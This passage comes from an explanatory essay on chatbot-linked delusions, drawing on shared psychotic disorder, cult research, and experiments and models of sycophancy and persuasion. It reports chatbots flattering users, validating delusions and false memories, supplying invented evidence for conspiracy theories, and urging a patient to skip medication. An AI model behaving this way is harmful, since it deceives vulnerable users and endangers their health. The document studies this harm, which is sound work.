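Separating two people who share a delusion tests whether one is sustaining the other's belief, just as losing access to the chatbot tested what was sustaining the belief of the man with the tap water. Suppose he convinces his wife that the neighbours are poisoning the water, and she then goes to stay with her sister. If she is drinking tap water again within a few weeks, he was probably sustaining her belief. If she still refuses after several months, she may now hold the belief without his support, or she may be ill herself.

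Sharon's *Shared Psychotic Disorder* describes an unusually clear case. A man developed delusions because of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, and his wife adopted them. She improved quickly once they were apart. She was not his blood relative, so a shared inherited illness can't explain her delusions, and her quick recovery suggests that he was keeping them going.

A stronger test would be to separate a pair, reunite them and see whether their beliefs change each time. *Shared Psychotic Disorder with Sexual Delusions* (Lew-Starowicz, 2012) describes a case that came close to this. A 64-year-old retired academic had been told by his wife that a mistress was taking him out at night, drugging him and making him sign financial papers. He remembered none of it but believed it because his wife said so. In hospital he once began to doubt the story, even though his doctors had lowered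 his antipsychotic dose. His wife visited every day, and after each visit he was sure of it again.

The effect of his wife's visits is more informative than a single recovery would have been, because if he were just getting better with time, he would have no reason to become convinced again whenever she came. But his doubt was brief, and she took him home before anyone could try a longer separation.

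Doctors in Kerala separated two patients to find out whether their shared delusion was imposed or simultaneous. *Folie à deux* (Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam et al., 2005) describes a woman of 40 and her son of 20 who believed that their neighbours wanted to kill them with witchcraft. The mother also accused the neighbours of poisoning their drinking water. The doctors put them in separate closed wards and treated only the mother with antipsychotics. After nearly a week the son was getting worse, so they medicated him too, and within a month he had recovered fully. He then moved in with an uncle, and both patients remained well during ten months of follow-up.

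Suresh Kumar and colleagues still classed the case as imposed, because the mother had fallen ill first and dominated her son, but accepted that mother and son might share a genetic predisposition. A week was also a short time to test a belief the son had held for about four years. Once he had both medication and a new home, nobody could tell which was keeping him well.

### What reviews of the cases found

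Mentjox and colleagues reviewed case reports published since 1974. They found that pairs did better in the short term when doctors separated them, particularly if the second person was a child, but few reports gave long-term results. Later authors are less hopeful about separation alone. Sharon writes that the second person's recovery most often follows separation together with antipsychotic medication. Lew-Starowicz cites earlier work in which most identical twins improved only temporarily after separation or not at all.

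One reason may be that many of the people who took on the delusion were ill themselves. Silveira and Seeman, in *Shared psychotic disorder*, reviewed cases published from 1942 to 1993 and concluded that the condition probably arises in predisposed people who are isolated together with someone psychotic. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, compared the 61 cases from that review with 42 newer ones. In the older set, 48 of the people who took on the delusion had another condition, such as depression, dementia or intellectual disability. In the newer set, 12 of 42 did, including six with schizophrenia.

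Arnone and colleagues infer that some of these people would have developed a psychiatric disorder anyway, and that the partner only determined when it began. If so, the partner played an amplifying role, and separation would probably not cure them.

Kinship explains at most part of the pattern. Arnone and colleagues counted 37 pairs of siblings or a parent and child among the 61 older pairs, and 19 among the 42 newer ones. Nearly all the rest were couples, who live together but aren't blood relatives. The reviews disagree about heredity. Arnone and colleagues stress how often the second person had mentally ill relatives, a history recorded for 54 percent in the older set and 29 percent in the newer one. Mentjox and colleagues found no sign in the literature that the second person had a hereditary predisposition.

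All of this evidence is weak. The newer review lists the treatments doctors gave, but not how many patients recovered after each. Eight of the second people had separation alone and 26 had medication alone. Arnone and colleagues take the heavy use of medication as a sign that separation is not enough, but doctors may have prescribed it without waiting to see whether separation worked. They also take the lack of a statistically significant difference in family history as a sign that the partners are similar. Only 10 of the first people and 12 of the second had such a history on record, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed. Even simple figures vary between accounts. Silveira and Seeman report in their abstract that 67.3 percent of their pairs were socially isolated, while Arnone and colleagues give 84 percent for the same review.

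There are also few published cases. *A typical shared psychotic disorder* counts 242 between 1877 and 2005, and doctors are more likely to write up a striking case than an ordinary one. *Folie à deux* (Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna, 2026) still describes the information on prognosis as insufficient.

The separation test is also partly circular. StatPearls advises doctors to consider another diagnosis if the delusions persist after the partners separate. Doctors who follow this advice exclude the cases where separation failed, so it will seem to work in the cases that remain. The same would happen with chatbots if doctors used the term "AI psychosis" only for patients who recovered after giving up the chatbot.

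### Separating a user from a chatbot

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) applies ideas from the treatment of shared delusions to the case of a 19-year-old man. He already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission, and was taking antipsychotic tablets, when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. It agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The chatbot could therefore make his illness worse by undermining his treatment, even if it added nothing to the delusion.

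His doctors talked with him about what the chatbot meant to him and the harm its advice had done, without arguing about whether Noah was right. He agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use it only for short supervised tasks and join a support group that met in person. He also switched to long-acting injections, so there were no daily tablets to skip. Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas note that his stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections, and since everything changed together, the case can't show how much the separation from Noah contributed.

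Most attempts to separate a user from a chatbot will have this problem. A person who stops using it at night also sleeps more, and one who enters hospital also gets medication and company. Recovery may also come first and cause the person to lose interest in the chatbot. Reports of patients who relapsed after returning to chatbots are more informative, for the same reason that the wife's visits are.

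### How people join cults

Cults may be the better comparison for healthy people who adopt strange beliefs. Augustin and colleagues make this comparison for cases where a chatbot seems to have started the belief. Researchers disagree about whether people join cults because of what the group does to them or because of what they were looking for.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton stressed what is done to people to change their beliefs. His *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) drew on interviews with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through political "re-education" in China, many of them in prison. Their captors or teachers controlled what they could hear and read, made them confess repeatedly, forbade them to question the doctrine and taught them jargon that cut off doubt. Later writers applied this model to cults, under names such as *coercive persuasion*, and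 courts have ruled on it. Few of the Westerners stayed converted for long after their release, which suggests that the prison had sustained whatever belief they showed there.

The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark paid more attention to the recruits. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), they described seven conditions for full conversion, based on their study of a small American group later identified as an early branch of the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies. The convert was under lasting strain, tended to see problems in religious terms, and already thought of himself as a religious seeker. He met the group at a turning point in his life, grew attached to a member, had few outside ties or let them weaken, and then spent a lot of time with the group. Without this last step, some people professed the doctrine but did not commit their lives to it.

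On this account, no single condition is enough, much as no single component cause is enough in Rothman and Greenland's model. Lofland and Stark worked backwards from people who had joined, which weakens their study because many others may have met most of the conditions without joining.

*The Making of a Moonie* (Eileen Barker, 1984) followed more than 1,000 people who attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. About one in ten joined, and fewer than one in twenty were still members two years later. The joiners were not especially suggestible or disturbed. People with obvious psychological troubles tended either not to join or to leave soon after joining.

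Barker's figures are strong evidence that the workshops could not overpower just anyone who attended. The workshops may still have had an effect, since without them some of the people who joined might never have heard of the church, or might have joined something harmless. The figures are also weak evidence about prisons like those Lifton studied, because people could leave the workshops. Chatbot users can leave too, and most come to no obvious harm.

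Most people who live with a delusional person do not adopt the delusion. Suresh Kumar and colleagues point out that many people with schizophrenia live closely with relatives who never come to share their delusions.

### Cult counterparts of the four roles

Recruitment into a cult corresponds to a chatbot's initiating role, but only if the recruit was not already heading towards such a belief. The converts Lofland and Stark studied were already seekers when they met the group, which gave their search a particular answer. Allyson, similarly, was already looking for a higher plane when ChatGPT supplied "the guardians".

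Isolation works like amplification, because it removes the people who might object. A cult can do this by filling a member's days and discouraging visits home. A chatbot can't physically confine anyone, but Torres cut off his friends and family after ChatGPT's replies encouraged him to. Lofland and Stark's condition about outside ties can also be met by someone who had hardly any to begin with.

Doctrine-building in cults corresponds to elaboration. A cult usually teaches every recruit the same belief system, which its founder and senior members developed over years. A chatbot can write a new one for each user, which makes it harder to tell which ideas came from the user and which from the chatbot.

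The object role resembles devotion to a cult leader. A member may come to believe that the leader is divine, just as a user may come to believe that a chatbot is conscious or holy. Either belief can become a reason to trust everything else the leader or chatbot says. But leaders usually claim the special status themselves and often gain obedience or money from it, whereas a chatbot may claim it only after the user suggests it.

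### Where both comparisons fail

In folie à deux the active partner already has a delusion, and a cult already has a doctrine, but a chatbot does not bring the same established delusion to every user. Brooks came to believe in a mathematical theory, and Taylor in a lost love. The people a chatbot has influenced therefore cannot be recognised by a common doctrine. Doctors also have no ill partner to treat, although the company can change the chatbot for everyone.

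The influence also usually starts with the user, who brings a premise that the chatbot reflects. At first the user is therefore closer to the active partner. Later the chatbot may add material that the user adopts, and their roles reverse. This pattern is closer to the circular cases that Mentjox and colleagues describe than to Lasègue and Falret's original pairs.

In the Nautilus interview *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), Osler gives a reason why chatbots reflect so much of what users tell them. If she tells a chatbot that she is nervous about tomorrow's presentation, it cannot check whether there is one. It has to accept some personal statements without checking them, or nobody would want to confide in it. People who share someone's distorted beliefs, by contrast, can still observe the world for themselves. The wife in the tap-water example may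 believe the water is poisoned, but she can notice that the neighbours drink it too.

A chatbot is also available at any hour. As Osler puts it, "I don't carry a cult tailored to agree with me in my pocket". In the newer set of folie à deux cases, the second person had been exposed to the first for about six years on average. Torres became convinced in about a week, and Østergaard's patient became severely deluded over eight weeks. These figures are not quite comparable, because the six years are the length of the exposure, not the time the belief took to pass. Still, they suggest that a clinician should not rule out a chatbot's influence just because the user had used it for only a month.

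Finally, a chatbot doesn't come with a group of fellow believers. Lofland and Stark's converts had grown attached to members, and someone who leaves a cult may lose friends and a home along with the belief. A chatbot user has no fellow members to disappoint, which could make the belief easier to give up. But members of a group may also quarrel about the doctrine, or quit and tell the rest why, and a private conversation with a chatbot has nobody else in it to do that.

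### "Digital folie à deux"

Despite these differences, the phrase has caught on. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, Hudon and Stip describe a possible "digital folie à deux" in which the AI is a "passive reinforcing partner". Their explanation draws on *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others think and intend. Some people with psychosis infer too little about other people's thoughts and intentions, and some infer far too much. Those who infer too much may credit a chatbot with feelings or motives, and its fluent, agreeable answers then seem to confirm them. Hudon and Stip offer this as a guide for research and make no causal claim.

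Dohnány and colleagues, who also simulated such conversations, prefer the term "technological folie à deux" for a feedback loop in which user and chatbot each make the other's next message more delusional, also called *bidirectional belief amplification*. Hudon and Stip use a similar phrase for a chatbot reinforcing a delusion the user already has, whereas in a feedback loop neither side has to be the source.

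This difference affects what to expect when the user stops using the chatbot. In the classic account, the passive partner recovers when the two are separated, and the active partner remains ill. If the chatbot is the passive partner, as Hudon and Stip suggest, the user is the active one. Taking the chatbot away might stop the delusion from growing, but the user would still need treatment. A quick recovery would be more likely if the user were the passive partner, a healthy person who had taken the belief from the chatbot.

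## Experiments and field studies on exposure to false claims

Case reports rarely establish what a user believed before talking to a chatbot. Researchers studying online misinformation faced this problem years earlier. People who watch a lot of false or extreme videos often agreed with them beforehand, so watching can correlate with belief even if the videos change nobody's mind.

### Who watches extreme videos

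In the late 2010s, critics said YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers down a "rabbit hole" towards extremist videos. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, looked for this pattern between July and December 2020 among 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the ones YouTube recommended. For 851 of them, the researchers also had answers to a 2018 survey that measured hostility towards women and resentment towards Black Americans.

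The 0.6 percent of participants who watched the most accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. Participants' hostility towards women, measured in 2018, predicted who watched. In the researchers' statistical model, expected viewing of these channels was about five seconds a week for someone with the lowest hostility score and 51 minutes for someone with the highest. The researchers defined falling into a rabbit hole as following a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel without subscribing to any channel of that kind. Only 3 percent of participants did this at least once.

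Most of these viewers seem to have held their views before watching. But YouTube had changed its recommendation system in 2019, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier system might have helped create the hostility measured in the 2018 survey. They therefore make no causal claim. Studies of chatbot conversations face the same difficulty, since a user who brings up a theory in one conversation may have got it from the chatbot in an earlier one.

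Knowing what people believed earlier also doesn't reveal what they would have watched without the recommendations. To estimate that, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built automated viewers. Four of them first watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One then watched the next 60 videos that the person had actually chosen. The others picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one. The researchers then calculated

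preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos.

A positive result means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations would have given them. Across 125 histories, most of them from people who watched a lot of far-right videos, the average was positive for all three rules, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. If the recommendations had any effect, then, they made these people's viewing more moderate. The histories date from 2021 and 2022, so they can't show what YouTube did before 2019. Automated viewers also have no beliefs, so the experiment measured what people watch, not how it affects their opinions.

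Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed this work in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) and found the same pattern on other platforms. Most people see little false or extreme content, and a small group with strong motives to look for it sees most of it. In the most comprehensive study they know of, researchers replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. After three months, the users' political attitudes had not measurably changed. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the review, told Undark that going from baking videos to Nazi websites is "very, very rare" (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024).

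*Scientific American* described a vigorous debate among researchers over this picture and cited another commentary in *Nature*, which argued that misinformation threatens democracy more than people think. Budak and colleagues warn that nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. They also want platforms to measure exposure among the small group at the extremes, where they think the risk of real harm is greatest.

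These findings carry over to chatbots only in part, because YouTube and search engines can return only existing videos and pages, while a chatbot writes new text to fit the request. Someone with a theory that nobody else holds can therefore get pages of support for it from a chatbot. People do also steer search engines towards what they already think. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a 2025 study in which people searched for phrases like "caffeine health risks" instead of caffeine's effects in general, and did not notice the slant.

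### Persuading people who are undecided

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, controlled for prior belief by randomly assigning people to conversations. Their four experiments included 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 went on to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory. They sent four or five messages on average, typically over five to ten minutes, and then rated the theory again.

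Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance, so a difference between them afterwards must come from the conversations. Using undecided people makes the comparison between arguing for and against a theory fair. If the researchers had instead sent sceptics to the chatbot that argued for a theory and believers to the one that argued against it, and believers happened to be more stubborn, the arguments for the theory would have looked stronger than they were. Undecided people also have room to move either way on the scale.

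With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The two effects were too close in size to call either larger. A version with the safeguards removed was about as persuasive, because the standard model already argued for the theory in 97 percent of the conversations in which it was instructed to.

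The table shows the results when each model was instructed to argue for the theory. An automated fact-checker scored the models' supporting claims from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the proportion that scored below 40.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | 5.9% |
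| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the rise by roughly two thirds, while the model remained about as good at talking people out of a theory. In about 15 percent of these conversations it did not try to argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it started to present facts. Costello and colleagues did not preregister this experiment, so they call its results exploratory.

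Accuracy did not remove the effect entirely. In each of the three GPT-4o experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a theory raised belief in it. Gemini made false claims more than twice as often as Claude but was no more persuasive. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by selecting suggestive ones and leaving out their context, and mathematical models suggest that a flattering chatbot that never lies could mislead people in this way.

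GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote the theory in only 21 percent of conversations. It refused in 16 percent and argued against the theory in most of the rest, which is why belief fell among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three newer models complied at least 88 percent of the time. They wrote about twice as much per conversation as GPT-4o, so length as well as skill may have contributed to their larger effects.

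Individual changes varied widely around the averages of 12 and 20 points. In the first experiment, 7 percent of those who heard arguments for the theory moved at least 40 points towards it, and 16 percent of those who heard arguments against it moved at least 40 points away. The scale may explain part of this difference, because participants started at 55 on average and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, and frequent users of AI moved less. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference.

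One participant initially gave a rating of 49 to the theory that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. The researchers then revealed the deception, and a second chatbot, given the whole conversation, rebutted the false claims one by one, after which the rating fell to 10. In the standard GPT-4o experiment, such corrections lowered the average rating to 3.2 points below its starting level.

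These corrections came within minutes, from a source that knew exactly which false claims to rebut. A wife who tries to correct her husband's false belief after four months has usually not read his chatbot transcripts, and he may have left his job because of the belief. The experiment shows that a new belief can be easy to reverse, which is a good reason to intervene early, but it is weak evidence about beliefs that people have held for months and acted on.

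Belief also changed more than behaviour. After talking with Claude, participants believed the theory 23 points more strongly, but the proportion willing to post in support of it rose by only about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Belief may be more closely tied to other kinds of harm, such as stopping medication, which a person can do without anyone else's approval.

Because all the participants chose a theory they already half believed, the experiments can't show a chatbot initiating a belief. They show chatbots amplifying beliefs and, to some extent, elaborating them, since the model supplied evidence that participants had not heard before. The chatbots were also instructed to persuade, whereas nobody, as far as is known, instructed ChatGPT to convince Torres that he was living in a simulation.

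A chatbot instructed to persuade keeps arguing for the same claim, while a sycophantic chatbot follows the user's view. If the man with the tap water says that he may be worrying over nothing, the persuading chatbot will give him another reason to worry, but the sycophantic one will probably tell him that he is right to be calm. Agreement is therefore less dangerous for someone who wavers than for someone whose thoughts keep returning to the same conclusion. For this reason, the 11.9 points can't be used to estimate the effect of sycophancy. Predicting the harm from a chatbot that drifts into agreement would also require knowing how often it does so and with which users.

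### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths tested agreement more directly, with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a hidden rule. Over three rounds, each person guessed the rule, said how likely the guess was to be right, and received another set of numbers from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people's first guess was too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

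The chatbot had five versions. The first chose numbers that fitted the person's guess, and the second chose numbers that contradicted it. The third gave sets of even numbers from a random list, regardless of the guess. The fourth was told to be enthusiastic and validating but had no instructions about the numbers, and the fifth was ordinary GPT-5.1, instructed only to run the task. Every version was supposed to give true examples of the rule, so the first could mislead people without telling them anything false.

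| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Numbers that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The validating version is missing from the table because Batista and Griffiths do not report its average confidence. Users of that version found the rule 11.8 percent of the time, about twice as often as users of ordinary GPT-5.1, so praise may have mattered less than the choice of examples.

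A calculation shows how such examples can mislead a careful reasoner. Suppose only even numbers up to 20 are allowed, and a player gives equal odds to two rules, "any even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two". There are 1,000 sequences of three that fit the broad rule and only 8 that fit the narrow one. The chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. If it drew this sequence at random from those that fit the true rule, the sequence is 1,000/8 = 125 times as likely under the narrow rule, and the player's confidence in that rule should rise from 50 percent to 125/126, or about 99 percent. But if the chatbot chose the sequence because it fitted the player's guess, it would have offered the same one under either rule. The example then provides no evidence for either rule, and the player's confidence should stay at 50 percent.

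Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. When a chatbot's examples depend on the user's guess and the user doesn't know it, each rational user becomes more certain, but as a group they get no closer to the truth on average, because the examples support right and wrong guesses alike. A study that reported only the group's average belief would find no effect, even though every user had become overconfident.

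The experiment fits this account, but with caveats. Most of the contrast in confidence comes from the random numbers, which quickly showed people that their guesses were wrong. Ordinary GPT-5.1 raised confidence by only 5 points. The difference in discovery rates between people given numbers that fitted their guess and people given numbers that contradicted it could be due to chance. Of the people who received random numbers, 16 percent left without giving a final rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. People also have little at stake in a number puzzle that takes about five minutes, whereas a person may badly want a theory about his own importance to be true.

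Experiments on political opinions come a little closer to testing real beliefs. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes one in which 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with versions of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, questioned them, or had no special instructions. Batista and Griffiths report that Rathje's team found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterward.

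Users won't reliably choose the chatbot that corrects them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot 3.66 for respect on average and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They also rated an ordinary chatbot higher than the objective one.

### False memories with a known source

In most conversations, it is hard to tell who introduced an idea. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* by writing the false details themselves. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and questioned most of them about it. Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

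One group answered the questions in a written survey, and another answered them in a chat with a chatbot that followed a fixed script. A third group answered them in a chat with a chatbot based on a language model, which also responded to the answers. If a participant said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot called the answer correct, praised the participant's attention to detail, and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. A control group saw no misleading questions until the memory test, which all four groups took.

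| Group | False memories at once | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions beforehand | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Responsive chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Each percentage is an average share of the five false details. The scripted chatbot raised false memories 16 percentage points above the control condition, and the responsive chatbot raised them about 10 points more than the scripted one. The misleading question started the false memory, and the replies then strengthened it and added detail. The experiment doesn't show whether the praise or the added detail had more effect, because the responsive chatbot always supplied both.

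A week later, the responsive group still had as many false memories as before, but the control group had nearly twice as many as it had at first. The chatbot's effect, measured as the gap between the groups, therefore shrank from 26 points to 16, a change that could not have been detected without a control group.

People can plant false memories too. Chan and colleagues cite a recent study in which 35 percent of participants came to report that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children, after researchers suggested it. The chatbot's success is therefore not evidence of a new power over memory. The chatbot's role also contributed, because participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot and had little reason to think it would mention a car that did not exist.

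For the clinical cases, the experiment is useful mainly because it shows that a chatbot can introduce a false idea to people who did not hold it and had no reason to want to believe it. But a false memory of a car is very different from a delusion. The person does not use it to explain anything else in their life, and most people would presumably give it up if they saw the video again.

### Trials that last for weeks

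A few randomised trials have followed people for longer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. One group had no chatbot. Participants in the other groups had twelve conversations with a chatbot about personal matters, including questionable plans such as neglecting sleep. Depending on the group, the chatbot affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them.

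Among people with the affirming chatbot, certainty stayed flat or declined slightly, whereas it should have risen if agreement steadily built up certainty. It also did not differ significantly from that of people with the neutral chatbot, and the affirmed group was no less willing to admit that they might be wrong. They were more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them, so researchers who compared only those two groups might have concluded that flattery raises certainty, when the challenges could have lowered it.

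The affirming chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact, which they rated at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family, though they spent no less time with other people. The effect is small, but it could matter for the amplification of false beliefs over a longer period, since friends and family are most likely to object to them.

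The trial left out one of the conditions in which spirals seem to develop. Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chatbot after every conversation, so what a participant said in one session could not affect its replies in the next. Participants also chose from a list of everyday topics and changed subject between sessions, so a single idea had little chance to develop.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied a belief relevant to the object role. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made some versions warm and others cold by directly altering the model's internal activity, which users can't easily undo by asking for a different tone. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences.

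At the end, people who had talked with the warm versions scored 4.9 points higher on belief that AI really is conscious than people who had talked with the cold ones. In a separate trial, where people had only one conversation and answered the questions a month later, the difference was 0.9 points and could have been due to chance. Repetition therefore seems to matter, although the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random. Part of the difference between warm and cold may also have arisen because the cold versions lowered the belief. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious.

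None of these trials measured delusions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users. No ethics committee should allow a trial that assigns people at risk of psychosis to a chatbot that agrees with everything they say. Researchers could instead give such people either an ordinary chatbot or one with extra safeguards, and follow both groups for months.

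### From minutes to months

An average effect over a few minutes shows that a chatbot's replies can change the beliefs of people who are not ill, so a chatbot can do more than reflect what its user already thinks. The effect can't be extrapolated to longer conversations at a constant rate, because 12 points in six minutes would become 120 points in an hour, on a scale that ends at 100.

The longer trials also show that one effect can weaken over time while another grows. Kirk and colleagues found that people at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Over the same weeks, people became sadder when conversations ended, and more so with the warm versions. Anyone extrapolating from the first day would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm chatbot and underestimated how attached they would become.

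A trial can also miss rare harm. Suppose that a chatbot makes one user in 10,000 delusional. A trial of 1,000 people would have about a 90 percent chance of including nobody who would become delusional. If one participant went from 0 to 100 on a belief scale, the group's average would rise by only a tenth of a point. If no one in the trial became delusional, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For a product with 100 million users, that would be 300,000 people.

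The 0-to-100 scales measure how firmly a person holds a belief, which is only part of what makes a delusion serious. *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that clinical delusions differ from common odd beliefs in how much they preoccupy a person, how firmly the person holds them and how much distress they cause. Two people can both rate their belief in the tap-water theory at 90, though one mentions it at dinner once a month and the other has not slept for three days because of it.

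Short experiments are convincing partly because other causes have little time to act. In six minutes, hardly anything else could have moved the participant in the aircraft-trail conversation from 49 to 99. Over four months of nightly conversations, a vulnerable person may also lose sleep, stop taking medication, quarrel with his family and fall ill for unrelated reasons. A trial can show that a chatbot is able to produce the effect it seems to have had on him, but establishing that it did so requires the history of his case.

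## Mathematical models and scripted conversations

Unlike a real user, a simulated one can have the same conversation again with a different chatbot. The simulation can be a set of equations or a program that writes the user's messages. Researchers can also send the same delusional messages to many chatbots and compare the replies. These methods make the counterfactual test easy to run, but they don't involve a real user.

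### A careful reasoner meets a flattering bot

Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether sycophancy could produce a delusional spiral in someone who was neither ill nor careless, so they simulated a user who reasons perfectly. She considers one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous, and at first gives each answer a 50 percent chance of being true. In the model, vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

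1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in about seven rounds out of ten.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as headlines from that day's news.
3. The bot reports one item. An impartial bot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic bot gives whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent one.
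4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the bot is impartial.

Each item is weak evidence, pointing towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. An alarming item is therefore 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so hearing one multiplies the user's odds on danger by 1.5. One alarming item raises her estimate of the probability of danger from 50 to 60 percent, a second raises it to 69 and a third to 77. A reassuring item divides the odds by 1.5, cancelling one alarming item.

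Chandra and colleagues call the spiral catastrophic once the user is at least 99 percent sure of the false claim, which means odds of at least 99 to 1. The user crosses this threshold when alarming reports outnumber reassuring ones by twelve, which gives odds of about 130 to 1. A margin of eleven gives about 86 to 1.

With an impartial bot this rarely happens, because reassuring reports come up more often than alarming ones. The chance that alarming reports ever get twelve ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 percent. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from a bot that never flatters to one that always does. The share of users who spiralled rose from near zero to half. Even a bot that flattered in one round in ten produced significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

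The rate stops at one half because a bot that always flatters gives users no information about vaccines. If a user happens to voice fear in the first round, the bot confirms it, which makes her more likely to voice fear in the second. The other half of the users become just as certain of the truth, but only because the bot confirms what they say too.

False evidence can mislead people without any flattery, so Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that invents reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. The random bot caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic bot at every level. In the model, a bot that always answered at random would push about 23 percent of users past the threshold within 100 rounds, less than half the rate for constant flattery. The difference comes from feedback between the user's opinion and the sycophantic bot's next report.

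### Truthful flattery and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping a chatbot from inventing things would prevent spirals. Their bot reported only true items but chose the one that best suited the user. It caused fewer spirals than the bot that could lie, but more than an impartial bot.

The truthful flatterer puts a user at risk if she already strongly suspects that vaccines are dangerous. When she voices fear, it reports an alarming item if either of its two items is alarming, which happens in 64 percent of rounds. When she voices confidence, it reports an alarming item only if both are, which happens in 16 percent. For a user who is 50 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, these rates average out to 40 percent, the same as with an impartial bot. Once she is more than about 71 percent sure, she hears more alarming reports than reassuring ones, and each alarming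 report strengthens her belief.

With a bot that always flatters truthfully, about 15 percent of users who start at 50 percent would eventually pass the threshold, compared with about 57 percent of those who start at 77 percent. With an impartial bot, fewer than 3 percent of the users who start at 77 percent would pass it. Truthful flattery therefore mainly endangers people who already lean towards the false belief, so its causal role is mainly to amplify. The later model in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) builds on this one and also has a critical threshold, beyond which sycophantic feedback strengthens the user's original leaning.

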